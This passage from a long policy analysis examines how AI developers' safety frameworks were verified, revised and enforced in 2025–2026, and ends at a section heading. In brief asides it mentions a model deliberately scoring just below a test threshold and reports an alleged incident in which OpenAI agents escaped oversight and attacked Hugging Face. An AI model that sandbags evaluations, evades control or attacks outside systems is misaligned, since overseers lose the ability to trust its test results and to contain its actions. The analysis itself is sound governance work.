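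Sealing a threshold doesn't ensure that the developer will later reveal it, either. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined an early version of the ledger and counted ten undisclosed findings past Anthropic's stated 90-day window, with 168 more approaching it. He complained that the policy's extensions and exceptions sent mixed messages. Anthropic has a good reason for some delay, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and by November software maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. A developer that had already released its model would have no comparable reason to keep a threshold sealed.

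### Leaving the threshold with someone else

Escrow solves the problem of a developer never revealing the threshold behind its hash. The developer gives its threshold to an outside agent before the test, and the tester sends the score straight to the agent, who announces whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer can't block the announcement by losing the random string, quietly withdrawing the entry or forgetting to reveal the threshold. It could also publish a hash of the threshold at the start, which would let everyone check that the agent hadn't changed the number.

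Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure preregistration track, with restricted files and an independent review of the methods before researchers collect any data. Legitimate auditors could see the plan without dangerous details becoming public too early. The review is an advantage over a hash because reviewers could object to a threshold of 100% before the test. Government institutes already hold secret tests, so keeping a threshold secret as well would be a small addition.

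An agent could also hold the power to approve changes. Anthropic's arrangement falls short of this because the board that approves changes is part of the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in approving outside reviewers, is only consulted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, its "central principle is trust". An outside agent with a right of refusal would prevent Anthropic from changing the policy alone. But the agent might block a sensible correction because it didn't understand the test, or approve everything to keep the developer's business, as auditors in Gujarat did.

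A weaker arrangement is to show the secret text to many people inside the company. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, and says it gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the trust. None of these readers is independent, but a document is harder to change quietly when the whole staff has read it.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

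Secrecy is easiest to justify for the contents of a test. A detailed biology test, for example, might show a would-be attacker which steps are hardest and which models can help with them. *Hashmarks* (2023) suggests publishing the questions with only hashes of the answers, so that people can check a model's answer without being given the correct ones. The paper describes this balance between secrecy and checking as imperfect. Adding a secret random string to each hash wouldn't protect answers short enough to guess, because people would need the string to check an answer.

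Disclosing the threshold itself is much less dangerous. A terrorist learns almost nothing from knowing that a company will hold back a model at 40%. The better argument for hiding the threshold is that engineers who know it could keep adjusting the model until it scores 39%, and a model whose training data included it could deliberately score just below it. But if the developer's own staff choose the threshold, they already know it, and a hash hides it only from everybody else. To hide it from the engineers, an outside agent or a separate team would have to set it.

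A public threshold, however, lets people object while there is still time to change it. Biologists could point out that a threshold of 40% is far too high, or that the test measures the wrong thing. Employees who see a score of 43% know that the company should stop, and so does anyone they tell. A sealed threshold gives up both advantages until the developer opens it, which may be after release. For most tests, it is probably best to publish the threshold and the planned response, and hide only the questions.

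### Proving which model took the test

All of this assumes that the tested model is the one customers later use. A company could pass with a cautious model and then sell a more capable one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the usual cryptographic remedy, in which the company publishes a commitment to its model during the audit and later proves, without revealing the weights, that each answer a customer receives came from that model. But in the workflow the paper illustrates, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could train a model to pass and then commit to that one.

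These proofs are still too slow for ordinary use. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a method that needs less computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a method about 15 times as fast as the best full proof on one small model, but with weaker guarantees. A safety test needs far fewer answers than a commercial service, so slow proofs might be tolerable for testing first.

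Secure hardware is a more practical option. Some modern chips can issue a signed statement of which software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from FAR.AI, explains that this can prove nobody has tampered with the code. Outsiders then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is a separate company from the developer being tested.

Anthropic has started building a tool of this kind, called "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that people could trace them to a specific set of weights. In May 2026 it publicly moved the deadline for a promised prototype from 15 May to 30 September, saying that other security work was more urgent. On 19 October it reported that it had a working prototype that checks outputs from its live systems, and that it now signs all text passing between models and software inside the company. The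 signatures had already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

In the same update, Anthropic renamed the project "inference verification" because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, and it may well be right. The project's stated purpose, however, is to protect the company's own systems from tampering, and Anthropic has not announced a way for outsiders to use the signatures to check a safety test.

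Even a perfect proof would identify only the model's weights. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 under different harnesses, and a valid proof could have accompanied either score, so the registered entry would still have to specify the harness.

### What happens after the seal is opened

Proof that a model exceeded its registered limit does not prevent the developer from releasing it. Suppose the developer registers one threshold, an outsider keeps the questions, the hash matches, and a proof shows that the right model scored 43% against a limit of 40%. The developer could still release the model and say that the test was flawed, or that a rival had just released something worse.

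These tools can make it almost certain that a broken promise will be detected, but they don't change what the developer loses by breaking it or gains by releasing the model anyway. If the gain is larger than the loss, the developer still has a reason to release the model.

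## 2025: the first models to approach the thresholds

For their first year and a half, the frontier safety frameworks placed little burden on companies, because no company had treated one of its models as possibly above a threshold that required much stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent in July. Both companies had rewritten their frameworks shortly beforehand, and some of the changes loosened rules that would soon apply.

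### Anthropic drops the promise to define the next level first

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and its warning tests before training any ASL-3 model. This was a sensible way for the company to bind itself, because otherwise it might have to define the next level of danger when it already had a possibly dangerous model ready for release.

Anthropic ended this commitment on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy. In the changelog, it said that keeping the commitment would add "unnecessary complexity", because dangerous capabilities don't naturally come grouped in levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

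Anthropic had a point, since a model might be very good at biology and mediocre at AI research. In version 2.1, the company also described some of the dangers beyond ASL-3, adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and splitting its AI research threshold in two. But it didn't publish tests that would show a model was approaching the new weapons threshold, and it left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

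Two months later, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and concluded that it did not. That conclusion may well have been correct, but outsiders had no test published in advance to compare it with.

Anthropic revised this promise openly, but could have been more open about it. The policy's changelog records the withdrawal and gives the reason. The summary on Anthropic's public history page describes the changes in version 2.1 as minor, and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, a journalist asked about the missing definition, and a company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

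### A narrower security standard, eight days before launch

The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights. These included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. A thief could use the weights to run the model without the company's safeguards. In version 2.1, Anthropic made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning, roughly, skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

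The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic applied it to any insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, regardless of their skill at theft. The standard still covered employees who couldn't get access, but it no longer covered the ones best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic did not say how many people this excluded.

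The company explained that it thought the main biological danger was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. ASL-3 security was also required for models that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but there the company was mainly worried that the model might sabotage its work, which wouldn't require theft.

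Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticized the change the day after Claude Opus 4 came out. He suspected that the excluded group might include a large share of the technical staff. He also noted that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against a gang that had taken over the account of an employee with access to the weights if it wasn't protected against that employee.

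According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), employees who wanted access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. These controls make a single stolen account much less useful. They also protect against a single dishonest employee, so it is unclear why Anthropic needed to exclude such employees from the threats the standard covers.

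Greenblatt found the reasoning about AI research even weaker. A careless or hostile group could steal a model that was good at AI research and use it to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, some of which might be far more capable than Claude Opus 4.

The timing also worried him, because Anthropic might have lowered the standard after failing to meet the old one, and could have been out of compliance for a while. He acknowledged possible innocent explanations, such as the company having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. Anthropic explained why it considered the lower standard sufficient, but did not say whether it could have met the higher one.

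One person replied to Greenblatt that companies understand a risk better as it gets closer, so even an unbiased company would sometimes relax a rule at the last minute. This is true, but a biased company would do the same, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Greenblatt answered that people need time to object before a company applies a weaker rule. Eight days is little time for that, especially when the company describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

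Greenblatt called the change quiet, which seems slightly harsh, since Anthropic published the new text along with its reasons and a marked-up comparison with the old version. But it did so too late for anyone to argue about the change before the launch. Greenblatt didn't think the immediate danger was very great, and he considered most other companies' policies worse.

### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

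Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had put the burden on the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not show this. It did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on several tests related to biological weapons, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still trying to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, and observed that this takes longer as models get closer to it. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not close. Greenblatt doubted that the evidence was good enough to rule out even Sonnet 4.

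Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. Its announcement described this as a proactive decision and noted that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. This understates the policy, which required the stronger safeguards because Anthropic also reported that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic should therefore have to show that the model is below the threshold before withdrawing the safeguards, whereas it could withdraw a voluntary precaution whenever it liked.

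To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's responses and block dangerous material. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks.

To meet the standard for security, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Such limits work because the weights are very large files. If they took up a terabyte and the company limited outgoing data to a megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said they did not yet make undetected theft very difficult.

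These measures had some drawbacks. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The standard also anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, near the bottom of that range.

Anthropic kept its promise, which is good evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to add these safeguards, and it acted before it was sure they were necessary. But the promise was fairly easy to keep. Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that it was already developing ASL-3 safeguards, so it had at least seven months to prepare, and there is no public sign that the safeguards delayed the launch. It had also just made the security standard easier to meet. The case shows that Anthropic would accept inconvenience for the sake of its policy,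 but not whether it would have given up a release.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It replaced the original four areas of risk with three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, leaving only High and Critical.

These changes mattered because the framework's thresholds and required safeguards apply to the tracked categories. Persuasion, one of the original four areas, was no longer among them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had turned a mandatory test for whether models could spread disinformation into a voluntary consideration. A reasonable argument for the change is that persuasion can be useful. In one experiment, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI also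 published criteria for which risks it would track, such as whether they were plausible, measurable and severe. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the company did not explain which criteria the excluded risks failed to meet. OpenAI had also dropped the first version's programme for finding new categories of risk.

The new framework was more precise in some respects. According to the definition METR quotes from it, a model has High capability in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. With the baseline year fixed, OpenAI cannot argue that its latest model is harmless because it is only slightly better than last year's. Anthropic's policy had a similar rule, with 2023 as the baseline year.

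OpenAI then weakened this protection by adding an adjustment clause. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI announced, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
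- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The third condition could be quite easy to meet, even though it looks strict. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little to the overall risk. The fourth condition is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally requires an 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with a score of 2, OpenAI could lower its own requirement to 3 and still be more protective, so the least careful company would largely determine how careful OpenAI had to be.

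The most valuable condition is probably the promise to acknowledge an adjustment, because OpenAI would break its own framework if it used the clause without saying so. Anthropic's similar clause, from October 2024, did not require the company to stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI made the revision openly. Its announcement drew attention to the clause and listed its conditions. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Competition provides a good argument for the clause, and Anthropic later used the same argument to justify much larger changes. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause in 2025.

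### ChatGPT Agent

Three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks such as booking travel. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but the company applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It later did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next major model.

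The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, approved of the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends classifying a model as High before the evidence is definitive and praises OpenAI for publishing a detailed report and bringing in outside red teams.

OpenAI kept its commitment here and arguably exceeded it. Its framework required the safeguards for models that crossed the threshold, and OpenAI had not established that ChatGPT Agent did. OpenAI had made its rules more flexible in April, but it still chose the more cautious classification in July. This is some evidence against the view that companies rewrite their frameworks only to avoid following them.

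ChatGPT Agent performed about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without classing it as High. If uncertainty justified the safeguards in July, it may have justified them in April too. ChatGPT Agent could use more tools, which might explain why OpenAI classed it differently. But OpenAI had not published a score at which it would begin to worry, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the models differed in risk or the company had changed its judgement.

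The classification also changed what outsiders needed to check. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they couldn't do enough harm, but now it had to rely on safeguards to prevent harm from a model that might be capable of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI the highest mark of any company for describing what such safeguards should achieve. But no company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

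### Google DeepMind's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. About three weeks later it published a short one, which critics found thin, and it added more detail afterwards. Google explained the delay by calling the March release experimental.

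In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. The companies that made those commitments had promised to be open about their safety work, including the role that governments and other outsiders played in testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

The Seoul commitments contained no deadline for publishing test results, so a breach is hard to prove. But they contained no exception for experimental models, and the public could already use this one. A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and a developer could postpone it indefinitely by calling each new release experimental. The episode is closest to a quiet revision, because Google applied an exception it hadn't announced and explained it only when people asked about the missing card.

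Google DeepMind also rewrote its framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares version 2.0, from February, with version 3.0, from September. One threshold in version 2.0 was AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0, the company removed the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

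Although version 3.0 was weaker in some respects, it was the only one of the twelve frameworks in the study to cover all four main kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind made both versions public but did not publish a list of these changes with its reasons, so readers had to compare the two texts to find them.

### xAI's missed deadline and Meta's promise to stop

xAI missed its own deadline for replacing its February 2025 draft with a final framework, which did not appear until August. This was a plain failure to keep a promise.

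In July, xAI released a powerful new model, Grok 4, but didn't publish its model card until the following month. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the capability thresholds in the February draft. The final framework omitted those thresholds. If the draft was never binding, as xAI could argue, then xAI had no binding framework when it released Grok 4, because it had missed its own deadline.

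xAI also weakened other parts of the text. In February it had committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies with a statement that it might do so. xAI gave no clear justification for these changes, so they count as quiet revisions. Outsiders have only the public wording to go by, so they can't tell whether xAI's internal practices changed too.

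Meta published its framework in February 2025 and described the catastrophes it wanted to prevent more concretely than most companies did. One was an AI system that could break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the company's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

This promise was unusually clear, but its threshold was narrow. A model would reach it only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can break into corporate networks, and Meta then builds one that is just as good. On a literal reading, Meta wouldn't have to stop, because its model isn't the only one that makes the attack possible. It would have had to stop if it had finished first. The promise also covered only cybersecurity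 and chemical and biological weapons, and left out the danger that an AI system might escape human control. Meta did not announce in 2025 that any model had reached the critical threshold, so it did not have to act on the promise that year.

### Twelve frameworks graded

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, the French nonprofit that had criticized Anthropic's 2024 revision, graded the published frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, one criterion was whether a company had clearly stated the greatest risk it would accept. Researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and gave lower marks for "we may" than for "we will". They then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas:

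| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
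| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because the researchers compared a new industry with much older ones. But they also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore have made their frameworks much stronger just by copying one another.

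The companies did especially badly at planning for risks they hadn't already thought of. Nine scored zero on this and the others scored no more than 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50%, on promises to halt development when safeguards were inadequate. xAI's score seems generous, because it had promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

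SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

A more important limitation is that the study graded what companies had written, so a company could score well by describing a careful process even if it set its thresholds far too high. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic ranked first for version 2.2 of its policy, which had the narrower security standard.

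None of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference, so all scored zero on that criterion.

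## 2025 and 2026: laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Until 2026, no American law specifically penalized a developer for breaking its own safety framework. That changed when California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves, and the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety testing, a way to shut models down and yearly outside audits.

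Legislators don't know what score on a biology test should worry people, and any number they put in a statute would soon be out of date. The companies know more, so the law lets them choose the number and makes it binding. A breach now carries a fine on top of any damage to the company's reputation. Breaches should also be easier to detect, because the company has to publish its rules and can't punish certain employees for reporting that it broke them.

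### What SB 53 requires

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, so a startup that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue would be exempt from them, however powerful its model.

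The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. The Act sets no capability thresholds itself and doesn't require outside testing. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

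When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

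The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still be liable for breaking them.

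Employees are the most likely to notice a breach, but the Act's new protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed this group. Other employees can still rely on California's general protections for people who report lawbreaking.

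Even a covered employee gets the new protections only for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, which could matter in practice. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

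Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, for instance whether a month of non-compliance is one violation or thirty. It also doesn't create an inspector. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says there is "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion.

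### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Unlike SB 53, the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. If the office uses that authority well, it could require the precision that SB 53 leaves to each company.

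The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which by default means models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

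Under that chapter, companies still write their own frameworks but have less freedom over the contents. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This partly restores the promise to define the next level first, which Anthropic withdrew in March 2025. Companies must test with strong elicitation and bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. When they change the framework, they have five business days to give the EU's AI Office the new text and an explanation, though the public may get only a summary.

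| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and safety chapter (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
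| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's maximum penalty is uncertain because the law firm Morrison Foerster has given two figures. Its *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while its *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, on the amended law, gives a cap of $1 million per violation. Both figures are far below the EU's maximum, under which a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

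### The allegations against OpenAI

SB 53 had been in effect for five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the model at the center of the dispute over misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had explained its narrower reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model.

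On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt because it couldn't work on its own for long periods. OpenAI based this judgement on proxy tests and the opinions of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks of autonomous work. So even if OpenAI was right about the wording, compliance depended on tests it had chosen and graded itself.

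SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with a justification if the explanation in the safety report materially changed the framework, but required nothing further if the explanation only clarified it. Only a court could settle which it had done, and only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, could bring the case. His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December he had announced no action over the release.

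Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The criticism is fair, because a company that is free to write its own rules should be able to write ones it will follow.

OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had not done so for its Astra models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This allegation would be easier to judge than a dispute over wording.

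California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had also issued a subpoena in August.

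The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

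The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because unfair-competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But SB 53's reporting rules might not cover the incident if the break-in hurt nobody. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and has to report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

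OpenAI seems to agree that SB 53 is too weak. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). No penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December.

### Replacing a promise with a weaker one

The biggest weakness of SB 53 is that a developer only has to follow its current framework. Suppose a company's framework bars the release of any model that scores 40% or more on a hacking test, and its new model scores 43%. The company could change the limit to 50% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. A court might hold that the old text was binding until the new one appeared, but the company can remove that risk by publishing the new text on Monday too.

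The company would have to justify the change, but nobody has to accept the justification. "A competitor has released a similar model" would probably be enough. The company may not even need to change the text if it has already given itself permission to relax its rules, because using that permission on its own terms would be compliance. OpenAI gave itself such permission in April 2025, in a clause about less careful rivals.

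The revisions of 2024 and 2025 came before the Act, but they help show what it would require and allow. Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened their frameworks in 2025 without explaining the changes. Under the Act, both companies would have to give reasons if the changes were material. Anthropic's October 2024 revision might have been a problem because the changelog left out the new footnote about competitors. The company's narrower security standard of May 2025 would have been lawful, since Anthropic published the text and its reasons eight days before the launch. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty. That release might have violated the Act, but xAI could have avoided a violation by rewriting the limit a week earlier.

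So the Act mainly makes developers disclose revisions to their frameworks that they could otherwise have made quietly. It does little to help anyone predict whether a company will honour its threshold next year.

A waiting period would prevent a company from rewriting its framework around a score it had just seen. A weaker rule could take effect 90 days after publication, or apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. To address companies' likely objection that they sometimes need to correct a bad rule quickly, the delay could apply only to changes that loosen a rule.

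### Deceptive claims and share prospectuses

Other laws can punish a broken safety promise more severely, even though legislators didn't write them for AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the US, has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deception, even where no law required the company to have one. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC also objected when the company weakened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. This is close to the rule that SB 53 lacks. But a court might not extend it to AI frameworks, because Gateway's customers had relied on the old policy when they handed over their data, and few people buy a chatbot subscription because of a capability threshold.

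The FTC sent civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials, which suggests that it is comparing what the companies did with what they told customers. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That suit concerns a consumer product, but the same theory, that a company misled people about safety, could also cover statements about capability thresholds.

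Total fines under consumer law can be large. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, far more than SB 53 would allow for any plausible number of broken promises.

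Securities law could cost developers even more. When a company first sells shares to the public, investors who buy them can sue if its prospectus contains a materially false or misleading statement, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. If a company sold $40 billion of shares and their value fell by 5% because investors learned that it had misdescribed its safety testing, the claim could reach $2 billion. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to check safety claims before publication.

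Securities law became relevant to safety frameworks in 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares and stated in its prospectus that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But securities law is a limited way to enforce promises. A sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong, such as "We believe our model is below the threshold," usually isn't a false statement, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. The law also protects people who lose money on shares, so a company that honestly warned investors that it might release dangerous models would have little to fear from it. Some investors might even prefer that company to one that promised to pause.

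### Whether liability makes companies promise less

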